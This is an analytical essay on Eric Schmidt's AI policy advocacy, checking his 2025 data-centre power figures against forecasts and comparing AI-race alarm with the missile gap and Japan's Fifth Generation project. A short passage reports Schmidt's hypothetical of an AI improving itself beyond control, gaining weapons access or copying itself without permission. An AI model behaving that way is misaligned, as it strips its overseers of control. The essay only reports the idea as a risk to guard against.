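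The chip request depended least on the claim that Americans underrated AI. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A recent chip shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. A legislator who thought AI was mostly hype could still decide that the subsidy, like the cheap backup in the hospital example, was worth its cost. The $40 billion for AI research was much harder to justify without the premise that AI was underrated.

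### From "underhyped" to energy "in all forms"

Schmidt made the argument again on 9 April 2025, to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By then he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which he had founded to continue the commission's work. According to the official transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, had heard Schmidt speak at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, his book with Kissinger. Guthrie came away with "a sense of mission" and wanted the full committee to hear Schmidt.

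"I honestly believe that the AI revolution is underhyped," Schmidt told the members. He said the new intelligence would change the country and the world in ways that people could not fully understand, and that nobody in the room, including himself, was "prepared for the implications of this".

Schmidt went on to argue that AI needed more electricity. People thought of AI as ChatGPT, he said, when it had become a system that could reason and plan, which takes far more computation and therefore more power. Companies were planning data centres of 10 gigawatts (GW), each needing as much power as ten average nuclear plants produce, but new transmission lines took 18 years on average. He said some people expected human-level AI within three or four years, the industry thought superintelligence could follow within a decade, and China was very close behind. "It is crucial that America get there first,"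 he said. He asked for "energy in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever", federal ways to override the rules that delay power lines, more skilled immigration and "light touch" regulation.

The claim that AI is underhyped supports only the first few of these steps. If AI can do more than people think, more people will probably want to use it, and data centres will need more power. But extra electricity would have brought AI's implications sooner without making anyone in that room better prepared for them. Schmidt's case for speed rests on competition with China, and in particular on the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first gains a lasting advantage. In terms of the earlier formula, he was claiming that *B*, the gain from building faster, is very large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

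Greater demand for computation also might not mean greater demand for power, since chips and programs become more efficient. Schmidt addressed this objection in the TED interview, recorded two days after the hearing. According to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he quoted an old industry saying, "Grove giveth, Gates taketh away". Andy Grove's Intel kept making faster chips, and programmers such as those at Bill Gates's Microsoft kept using up the gains. Schmidt added that planning alone would multiply the computation needed by at least 100 and perhaps 1,000, citing reports from the investment firm a16z.

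When Guthrie asked how burning more fuel could be compatible with dealing with climate change, Schmidt replied that AI would discover new materials and energy sources, making the future "so much cleaner". His argument assumes that AI will make these discoveries and that people will deploy them in time to offset the extra emissions, but he offered no figures for either.

### Checking the power figures

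Schmidt told the committee that the estimate he thought most likely had data centres needing "an additional 29 gigawatts" by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. The total of 96 GW is consistent with his remark at TED that America needed another 90. He named no source for the estimate at either event, and the figures do not appear in his written testimony.

Another witness, former deputy energy secretary David Turk, cited the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory in California. Berkeley Lab (2025) reported that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity, and projected that they would use between 325 and 580 by 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent. Divided by the hours in a year, these totals give an average draw of 20 GW in 2023 and 37 to 66 GW in 2028. That is a rise of 17 to 46 GW over five years, so 29 GW by 2027 looks reasonable, though somewhat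 early.

The laboratory's updated report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that data centres used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Whether Schmidt's 96 GW agrees with this depends on whether he was counting grid connection capacity or average use. Operators request much larger connections than their data centres use on average, because they need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that average use is about half of the connection capacity. The first two rows of the table come from their forecast, and the third comes from S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

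| What the figure counts | Starting level | Forecast for 2030 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average draw | 22 GW in 2024 | 74 GW | 52 GW |
| Grid connections | 44 GW in 2024 | 148 GW | 104 GW |
| Grid power supplied, including cryptocurrency mining | 64 GW in 2025 | 183 GW | 119 GW |
| Schmidt's testimony (he did not specify) | not given | not given | 96 GW |

Schmidt's figure was close if he meant grid connections, but nearly twice the laboratory's if he meant the power that data centres would actually draw. At TED he equated it with 90 nuclear power plants, which makes sense only if data centres draw nearly all of that power, so that version of the claim was probably much too high. Smith and colleagues warn against assuming that each gigawatt of connection requires another gigawatt of power stations.

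Schmidt's forecast for 2027 will probably hold, at least for capacity. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that companies added 8.5 GW of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts another 13.6 GW in 2026. They would then need to add only 7 GW in 2027 to reach Schmidt's 29 GW. Goldman Sachs expects them to add 36 GW that year, so his forecast would hold even if four fifths of that capacity were late. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that AI data centres alone will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

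Professional forecasters have also had to raise their forecasts. Two months after the hearing, S&P Global's analysts expected data centres to draw 58 GW from the grid by the end of 2025 and 117 GW in 2030, a rise of 59 GW. The actual figure for 2025 was 64 GW, and by April 2026 the analysts expected a rise of 119 GW by 2030. Schmidt's figure for the rise was well above S&P's in 2025 and is now below it, though both are forecasts and companies have not yet built most of the data centres involved.

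According to the committee's transcript, Schmidt also gave a much stranger figure, saying many people thought the industry's share of electricity generation would go from 3 percent to 99 percent. Iyer (2025) gives the same number in *Transcript*, a lightly edited version published by Tech Policy Press, but tells readers to check the audio before quoting. A social media user, festal, quotes the passage from that transcript with 9 percent instead of 99.

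Schmidt probably said 9 percent, not 99. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that the United States used about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Another 96 GW running every hour of the year would add 841 terawatt-hours. Even if nobody else used any more electricity, data centres' share would rise to only 21 percent. A figure of 99 percent would contradict Schmidt's next sentence, whereas 9 percent is only a little below the laboratory's current forecast. It also matches the highest of the scenarios for 2030 from EPRI, an electricity research institute, which ran from 4.6 to 9.1 percent, though there is no proof that Schmidt took the figure from there.

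The larger number spread anyway. Wilkins took it literally and criticised Schmidt for it in *Former Google CEO Tells Congress That 99 Percent of All Electricity Will*, an article for the technology site Futurism. In July 2026 President Trump went further and said that the AI industry needed more energy than the whole country was producing. Jacobson (2026) rated this mostly false in *Data centers need a lot of energy, but President Donald Trump's estimate*, a PolitiFact fact check, because recent analyses put the share at 9 to 25 percent at various dates between 2028 and 2050. Nothing shows that Trump got the idea from Schmidt. But a member of Congress who believed either number would conclude that the country needed to double its power supply, whereas the laboratory's forecast calls for a large but familiar kind of expansion.

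### What became of the requests

| Request | Year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $35 billion for chip making | 2021 | Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with $52 billion for semiconductors |
| $40 billion for AI research | 2021 | Money came in much smaller amounts |
| Technology council in the White House | 2021 and 2025 | Did not exist in April 2025 |
| "AI-ready" military and intelligence agencies by 2025 | 2021 | No clear test of success |
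| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 2021 and 2025 | Schmidt was still asking in 2025 |
| Energy "in all forms" | 2025 | Help for coal, nuclear power and data centres, but less support for wind and solar |

The commission's clearest success was the request that made sense even if AI was not underhyped. It is hard to know how much credit the commission deserves, because the chip shortage and fears for Taiwan were already pushing Congress the same way. It did have some influence by then, since several of its earlier recommendations were already in the latest defence policy bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. The success was not secure, however. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, complained at the hearing that Trump had threatened the month before to repeal the act.

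The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* mentions one federal research project, a $400 million network of automated laboratories that the National Science Foundation announced. That is 1 percent of what the commission wanted. The larger sums came from companies. In *Mills Written Testimony*, Mills (2025) told another House committee in April that private firms would probably spend a total of a trillion dollars on data centres before 2030. The United States therefore built AI quickly without the federal down payment, which suggests that the commission overestimated how much speed depended on it. But Schmidt and Work also wanted the money because they worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, and they were right about that. At TED, Schmidt said the United States and China were the only countries willing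 to spend enough.

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), submitted for the hearing, Schmidt wrote that the technology council "still does not exist" four years on, leaving the government's efforts fragmented. A commission of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was still calling for an enduring national AI strategy in 2026. Whether the military met the readiness deadline is harder to judge because the 2021 letter gave no measure of being "AI-ready". When Guthrie asked what the coming advances would mean militarily, Schmidt brought up a war over Taiwan, described swarms of intelligent drones and said, "We collectively are not ready for that." By his account, then, the military had not fully met the goal.

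The outcome of the energy request was more complicated. The day before the hearing, Trump had signed orders to keep open coal plants that were due to close. In May 2025 he ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Schmidt had complained at the hearing that even a fast approval took 12 years (Buntz, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO details massive AI energy needs at House hearing*). In July Trump ordered quicker permits for large data centres and published an AI Action Plan. SCSP (2025), which says its advocacy builds on the 2021 commission's work, welcomed the plan as a "critical component" of winning the economic and technological competition.

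Renewable energy, by contrast, lost federal support. Climate Power's *Trump Lies About "Unleashing All Forms of Energy" to Power AI* points out that Trump promised all forms of energy weeks after signing a law that cut federal support for wind, solar and batteries. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, but witnesses at the hearing had also warned against such cuts. Turk said that renewables and storage would make up 93 percent of the capacity added to the grid in 2025, and that repealing two tax credits would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year. Schmidt agreed that it "makes no sense to shut down the renewable stuff". The administration accepted his warning about AI and China but acted only on the advice that fitted its existing energy policy.

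Much of the new electricity supply would be useful even if AI disappointed. Smith and colleagues calculate from the grid regulator's forecasts that data centres will account for only about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Like the chip subsidy, transmission lines that also serve factories and homes are therefore worthwhile under a wide range of beliefs about AI. A gas plant that serves one remote data centre is more of a bet on AI. More supply may also speed up AI less than Schmidt hoped, since Goldman Sachs names shortages of parts and labour as the most common causes of delay.

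By 2026, the question of who would pay for AI's energy threatened the expansion of data centres. Turk had told the committee that without protections for consumers, energy prices would "go through the roof" and the public would lose trust in AI. S&P Global cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of data-centre projects in 2025. Schmidt had asked Congress that year for more energy of every kind. Within a year, he acknowledged in the Fortune commentary *Eric Schmidt* (2026) that many Americans blamed AI for their electricity bills and that at least six states were considering moratoriums on construction. He proposed that technology companies build data centres beside their own power sources and stop relying on the grid that serves households.

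### Who stood to gain

Schmidt signed that commentary as co-founder and chairman of Bolt, a data-centre and energy company. Critics had been objecting to his business interests, and those of other commissioners, since the commission. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs* notes that the commissioners included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google were also members. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the commission wanted the government to build "shared cloud computing access", among other things. Wilkins writes that Schmidt had undisclosed investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, which ethics experts called "technically legal".

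The 2025 testimony raises the same problem. Schmidt asked Congress to make fusion energy a national priority and to invest significantly in space infrastructure. He told the members that he was investing in fusion, but he did not mention in his written testimony that he owned a rocket company. Two days later, at TED, he said he had bought the company because it was interesting. The other witnesses had interests too. Manish Bhatia of the chip maker Micron asked for a larger and longer tax credit for chip factories, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells data for training AI, asked for federal investment in data. When Representative Diana DeGette asked whether any witness disagreed that the country needed much more energy, none did. Turk, the only one of the four who did not come from business, wanted as many AI data centres in the country as possible.

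The usual argument for relying on insiders is that they know the most. Schmidt and Work made a version of this argument in 2021, writing that the commission's business leaders found slow progress in government especially frustrating "because they know it's possible" for large institutions to adopt AI. A commission without anyone from the leading companies would have known much less about what was coming. Schmidt's predictions about AI's abilities have also held up well. He told the House committee that within a year the industry would be building AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

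But the reply applies only to subjects that insiders know about. Schmidt was an outsider on electricity, and told Representative Bob Latta that he didn't understand the structure of that industry as well as Latta did. Turk made a related point about safety, that AI companies have a profit motive and no nuclear or biological weapons experts of their own. Someone could also know what AI will be able to do without knowing whether the taxpayer, the technology company or the household should pay for its power.

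A conflict of interest is a reason to seek figures from another source. The committee had Berkeley Lab's figures on power, but much less on China, even though the case for urgency rested on the witnesses' claims about Chinese progress. When Latta asked about regulation, Schmidt first suggested that the government find out, at the secret and top secret level, "what China is actually doing". This was sensible advice, but odd from someone who had already urged Congress to act on his own assessment of the race. Others had once urged Congress to act on a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

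### The warning against a race

Schmidt's support for building AI faster had limits. A month before the hearing, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They argued against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, on the model of the Manhattan Project, because a rival state that feared permanent domination would sabotage it first. They compared this threat of sabotage to nuclear deterrence and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen their own economies and chip supplies.

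At TED, Schmidt acted out a dangerous scenario in which one country is six months ahead of another on the way to superintelligence. The country behind could never catch up, because AI would be improving itself faster and faster. It would try to steal the leader's code, then to infiltrate the project with spies, then to tamper with the model. If these failed, it would consider bombing the data centre. Schmidt thought this was probably five years away and said that foreign policy experts had not thought about it.

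He also told the audience that people should be ready to unplug an AI system if, for example, it improves itself beyond anyone's control, gains direct access to weapons or copies itself without permission. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI, had argued at the same conference that laboratories should stop developing AI that acts autonomously. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns "very legitimate" but replied that stopping doesn't work in a globally competitive market, so the industry needs guardrails instead. In a GZERO Media conversation, *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he complained that no one was debating how people would coexist with such an intelligence. In his written testimony, he called for dialogue with China about bioterrorism and accidental escalation.

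These positions are partly compatible. A country can build power lines and chip factories, talk to its rival and still refuse to start a secret project to dominate the world. The sentence about getting there first is harder to reconcile. If a six-month lead could provoke an attack on a data centre, a committee that helps America get ahead also makes that attack more likely. Schmidt left this out of his opening statement. In the earlier formula, the lead adds to both *B* and *A*, the added harm.

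Other advocates of speed, including Marc Andreessen, whose firm produced the computing estimates that Schmidt cited, avoid the difficulty because they consider the danger much smaller. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. If they are right about the danger, the case for building faster does not depend on superintelligence or a race with China.

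Mark Mills, an energy analyst, made such a case in his testimony. He argued that if AI merely returned US productivity growth to its late twentieth-century average, it would add a cumulative $10 trillion to the economy by 2030. That growth rate is far below the 30 percent a year that Schmidt mentioned at TED, for which he said economists had no models. Mills's claim is also easier to check, because anyone will be able to look up productivity growth by 2030, while nobody can observe what would have happened if China had reached superintelligence first.

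## The missile gap and the Fifth Generation project

Between 1957 and 1961, many American politicians and defence experts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In the early 1980s, American and British computer scientists feared that Japan would take the lead in AI. Those who raised these alarms said their countries were complacent and asked for money to keep up, as Eric Schmidt later did about China. Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan gained the predicted lead, and enough time has passed to compare the warnings with what the two countries built.

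### Sputnik and the Gaither report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Dwight Eisenhower had expected something like this. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, quoted in Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, recalled him saying that he had worried about a Soviet satellite for at least three years. The public was much more alarmed than Eisenhower, who didn't consider Sputnik itself a threat, though he learned something from it about Soviet missiles.

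A month later, an advisory panel gave him a secret study, later known as the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman. The government had asked for it that spring, before Sputnik, mainly to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. More than ninety people contributed. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the steering committee included the presidents of Williams College and the Brookings Institution, a Bell Laboratories scientist and a manager from an electronics laboratory.

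The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) went well beyond civil defence. The panel feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. It wrote that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, and that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the country failed to act at once. It also wanted to educate the public to avoid "the danger of complacency".

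The panel gave the highest priority to spending $19 billion over five years to protect the bombers and raise the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. Fallout shelters and other defences for civilians would cost another $25 billion. In its most expensive year, the full programme would have added almost a third to the defence budget, which was then $38 billion a year.

Only some of these requests depended on the missile forecasts. The panel wanted 600 American missiles to match the force it expected the Soviets to have. But it also thought Soviet bombers could already catch the American ones on the ground, and that putting crews on alert would fix this. The alert was worth having even if the Soviets never built an ICBM. Eisenhower ordered further studies of most of the proposals. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*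 shows the head of civil defence arguing in January 1958 for $22.5 billion of fallout shelters, but Eisenhower never funded a programme on that scale.

### The forecasts and the count

The highest official forecast, made in December 1957, was that the Soviets would have 500 operational ICBMs by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies issued a lower forecast, from which the air force dissented. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of studies published by the CIA and the Kennedy Library, includes a comparison of the 1960 forecast with the launchers the Soviets actually had.

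| Middle of | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. By then the missile gap was in America's favour, and probably had been since 1959.

Democrats used the supposed Soviet missile lead against Eisenhower's Republican administration before the 1960 election, and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his presidential campaign. In 1959 the defence secretary had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, partly because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The senators who questioned the CIA's director, Allen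 Dulles, a week later thought this looked like changing the method to get a better answer.

Kennedy received an intelligence briefing during the campaign, but it is unclear how much he learned from it. Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that a historian compare Kennedy's speeches before and after the briefing to see whether he toned them down. Even the CIA could not have given him a firm count of Soviet missiles that summer. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined, but one mission could not cover every possible launch site.

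In April 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told the CIA that Soviet boasts about missiles were a bluff. In June, US intelligence agencies still disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviets already had. The army and navy said "a few", and the air force said at least 120. New satellite photographs that summer settled most of the argument, and in September the agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

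The Soviets had built few because their first ICBM was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed an enormous launch site and used a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a small number and wait for a better design. The missile gap was therefore a false alarm, since the Soviet force would have been small whatever the United States did. (Penkovskiy warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, and by the early 1970s they had more ICBMs than the United States. Like the early enthusiasts for speech recognition, the alarmists got the date badly wrong.)

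### Why the error lasted

The main cause was Soviet secrecy. Foreigners could not travel freely, and the CIA had no spies with access to the missile programme for most of the 1950s. Soviet leaders also claimed to be mass-producing missiles. To disprove this, analysts had to show that a very large country had no missiles anywhere, which is much harder than finding one. In April 1960 a group from several agencies assessed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range and rated four others "possible" and none "probable". Some air force officers replied that the missiles must be well hidden. General George Keegan of the Strategic Air Command gave briefings on missiles supposedly concealed in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

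Analysts also relied on worst-case assumptions, some of which they had made before there were any missiles to count. Fred Kaplan gives an example in a history of nuclear strategists that Bird and Bird reprint in part. In July 1955 American observers at a Moscow air display counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that production would speed up, and by 1956 the official forecast was 500 bombers within a few years. That number seemed plausible because American studies had found that the Soviets would need roughly 500 to hit their supposed targets.

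Economists at the CIA then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. The last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, rather than the ten used in the forecast. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast after Sputnik but kept their belief about what the Soviets wanted. In Kaplan's account, air force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and left the number at 500.

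The people who supplied the high numbers often gained from them. A large Soviet missile force was the air force's best argument for a large one of its own, while the army and navy, which competed with it for money, produced the lowest estimates. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. In August 1958 he and his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president, told Dulles that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted six. Lanphier correctly pointed out that a missile needs at least twenty tests before it is ready for use, so six could not lead to a hundred working missiles within a year or two. He took this to mean that the CIA had missed some tests, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast of a hundred missiles was wrong.

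American secrecy also made the error harder to correct. Eisenhower had asked Goodpaster to find out why the forecast Soviet bombers had not appeared, and the answer made him doubt the missile forecasts as well. But he would not tell Congress about the U-2, so he could only ask his critics to take his word for it. Outside the government, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958. Its analysts checked that their conclusions held even if the Soviets attacked with only 150 missiles, but did not know that some agencies expected them to have 50. One of the analysts, Albert Wohlstetter, warned influential readers of the magazine *Foreign Affairs* against returning to a "deep pre-Sputnik sleep". The Gaither report stayed secret until 1973, when The New York Times won an appeal for its release.

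Secrecy only partly explains the American overestimate of the Soviet ICBM force. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence and estimated that force more accurately, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The Americans' assumptions led them to a higher estimate than the evidence required.

### What the alarm paid for

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes. The air force put bombers on alert and spread them over more bases. The United States then deployed missiles in submarines and underground silos, where an enemy could not easily destroy them in a first strike. These measures made a surprise attack less tempting however many missiles the Soviets had, but the need to deter such an attack doesn't explain the size of the build-up. It continued after the satellites had shown there was no missile gap, and by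 1967 the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs. Many historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind.

Many people value the other results of the Sputnik scare more highly. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and teaching in subjects such as science and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose by almost $100 million in one year, to $134 million. Eisenhower's government also set up the space agency NASA and a military research agency, ARPA, which later paid for the network that grew into the internet.

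Fear helped make this possible. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of persuading people through fear, with rewards as well as risks. But science and education were worth funding without a missile gap, much as Schmidt's chip subsidy was worth considering without any view about AI. A false threat can get a good programme through Congress, but it doesn't show how big the programme should be, and the same threat also won funding for weapons that the true missile count would not have justified.

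### Japan's Fifth Generation and the answers to it

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Engineers grouped earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. The fifth was to use many processors in parallel and reason by logic. A programmer would give it facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the machine would work out what followed. The planners hoped that within ten years such computers would converse in ordinary language and serve as a basis for AI.

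Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American audience in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that Japan could dominate computing, and that if America let this happen, it might become a farming country in a postindustrial world. They urged a response that included a national centre for "knowledge technology". Feigenbaum was well qualified to judge the Japanese plans because he was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He had also co-founded companies that sold them. The warning was easy to believe because Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips.

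The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (formerly ARPA), began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. DARPA had begun planning it before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out, so the book can't have been the only cause. In October 1981, Britain had sent academics, officials and executives to Japan to explore working together, and they attended the conference where the Japanese presented their plans. The British government then set up its own programme, named after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that proposed it.

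| Programme | Years | Approximate cost | Main aim | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Ten years from 1982 | ¥57 billion, or $300–400 million | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Working machines and advances in logic programming, but a commercial failure |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | No general machine intelligence, but useful work on self-driving vehicles, logistics and hardware |
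| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | A stronger computer industry through joint research | More cooperation between firms and universities, but no commercial revival |

The Japanese researchers built their parallel machines. But the ordinary computers that American companies sold were improving so quickly that special hardware for logic soon had little advantage, and hardly anyone bought it. The American response cost about three times as much as the Japanese project, though Japanese companies also spent their own money on computing.

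DARPA's spending produced useful technology even though it failed to reach its main goal. Researchers built vehicles that steered themselves with video cameras and laser scanners, as many driverless cars do today. The agency also funded DART, a program that planned the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. By 1995, according to a common estimate, DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Britain got less for its money from the Alvey programme. In 1990, the year the programme ended, Japan's Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker.

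A self-driving vehicle and a logistics program could have won funding on their merits without a Japanese threat, though perhaps less of it and later. The threat also tied the research to a promise of machine intelligence within ten years, which nobody could keep. Starting in 1987, a new head of DARPA's computing office made deep cuts to its AI spending. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that computers able to use knowledge would matter enormously. But such computers took about forty years to arrive, came mostly from American companies, and learn from huge amounts of text instead of following rules written by specialists.

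### When open debate corrects an exaggerated threat

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs of it:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
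- worst-case claims about many unrelated matters at once
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence
- circular reasoning

The first sign is hard to apply to the missile gap, because few disinterested experts had access to the evidence. The last two fit better. Air force officers treated a photograph of a possible site as evidence of missiles and the absence of missiles as evidence of concealment. They also assumed that the Soviets wanted a force able to destroy a long list of American targets, calculated how large that force would have to be, and accepted the result as a forecast.

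In the theory Kaufmann examines, democracies should catch such mistakes because voters suffer from a bad foreign policy and so have good reason to scrutinise the arguments for it, while opposition parties, journalists and independent experts expose the weak ones. He gives several reasons why this failed before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The government moved the debate from whether it could contain Iraq to whether Iraq would attack Americans. It also controlled the secret intelligence and had more authority than its critics. The opposition and the press put up little resistance, and the attacks of September 2001 had left people frightened. In October 2002 the government published part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents until July 2003.

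Scholars still argue about this account, and *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offers competing explanations of what went wrong. The missile gap suggests at least one addition: a president with secret evidence can obstruct debate even when he is right, because his opponents can't check what he tells them. In Iraq the White House used its control of intelligence to exaggerate a threat, whereas in 1960 it doubted the threat but couldn't convince its opponents because it kept its evidence secret.

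The debate about the Fifth Generation was much more open. The Japanese had announced their plans at an international conference and invited Britain to take part. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in *The New York Review of Books*. But few people had much reason to join in. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a study of American threat inflation, explains how interest groups dominate debates about risk when a policy benefits a few people and everyone pays for it. A programme of a billion dollars over ten years cost each American about 40 cents a year, but it could provide most of an AI laboratory's budget. AI researchers were also best able to judge the Japanese plans.

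In 1960, senators had a reason to study the missile estimates but could not see the evidence. The Japanese plans were available to taxpayers in 1983, but few had much reason to study them. Open debate is therefore most likely to correct an exaggerated threat when critics can see the evidence and have a reason to study it.

### The defence that leaders had to act before they knew

Many scholars think that "threat inflation" is often an unfair charge. Thrall and Cramer describe the realist view in international relations that leaders can never be certain of a rival's capabilities or intentions. Preparing for the worst may then be responsible and look foolish only in hindsight. Intelligence analysts made the same argument in 1961. In a draft note included in the CIA review, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the joint estimates, called the evidence on Soviet missile deployment "fragmentary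 and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but wrote that the ICBM was so dangerous that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

Kent was right that planners needed numbers, because they had to decide how many missiles to order and without an estimate they would have had to guess. But the February 1960 forecast gave a range of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, which was far too narrow given that the agencies had not identified a single operational launch site. A range from a handful to 200, with a probability for each part of it, would have been more honest and more useful. By the weather forecasters' rule, a small chance of 200 Soviet missiles could justify putting bombers on alert, which was fairly cheap, without justifying 600 new missiles.

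The realist argument is also strongest when waiting is dangerous and the precaution does little harm. The Security Resources Panel thought waiting was very dangerous, so it had good reason to want the bombers protected at once. Japanese computers posed no comparable danger in 1983. If the Japanese had succeeded, American companies would have lost sales and had to catch up. The government could have waited a year or two for better evidence at little risk.

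### Whether anyone paid for a measurement

In both episodes, governments paid to have the threat checked but got the answers after committing much of the money. The Security Resources Panel complained that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged it to get better intelligence "even if some risks have to be taken". Eisenhower approved the Corona satellite in February 1958, three months after receiving the report, but the first thirteen attempts failed.

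A simple calculation shows why he was right to persist. If a purchase costs *K*, and a measurement has a probability *q* of showing that it is unnecessary before the government commits the money, the measurement is worth up to *qK*. If half of the panel's $19 billion depended on the missile forecasts, and satellites had a one in five chance of settling the question in time, they were worth up to 0.2 × $9.5 billion, or $1.9 billion, before counting any other use. They had another use in 1961, when the new count exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin.

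The CIA's count of Soviet missile tests had already provided some evidence about the missile gap. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since the previous November, not the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that they were not in a hurry. U-2 flights could have provided more evidence, but Eisenhower stopped them over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly in the hope of an arms agreement. He had a serious reason for caution, since the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960 before it reached its next targets, which included a suspected missile base.

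Measurement settles an argument only if people trust whoever does the measuring. The satellite photographs convinced nearly all the intelligence agencies in 1961, although the air force still disagreed about how quickly the Soviet force would grow. Before the Iraq war, by contrast, international inspectors looked for a nuclear weapons programme and found none, but Vice President Dick Cheney said their director was wrong. According to Kaufmann, Americans in a December 2002 poll said by 52 to 36 percent that they would trust the government over the inspectors. He suggests longer terms for intelligence chiefs and fewer political appointees, to make it harder for politicians to influence what analysts report.

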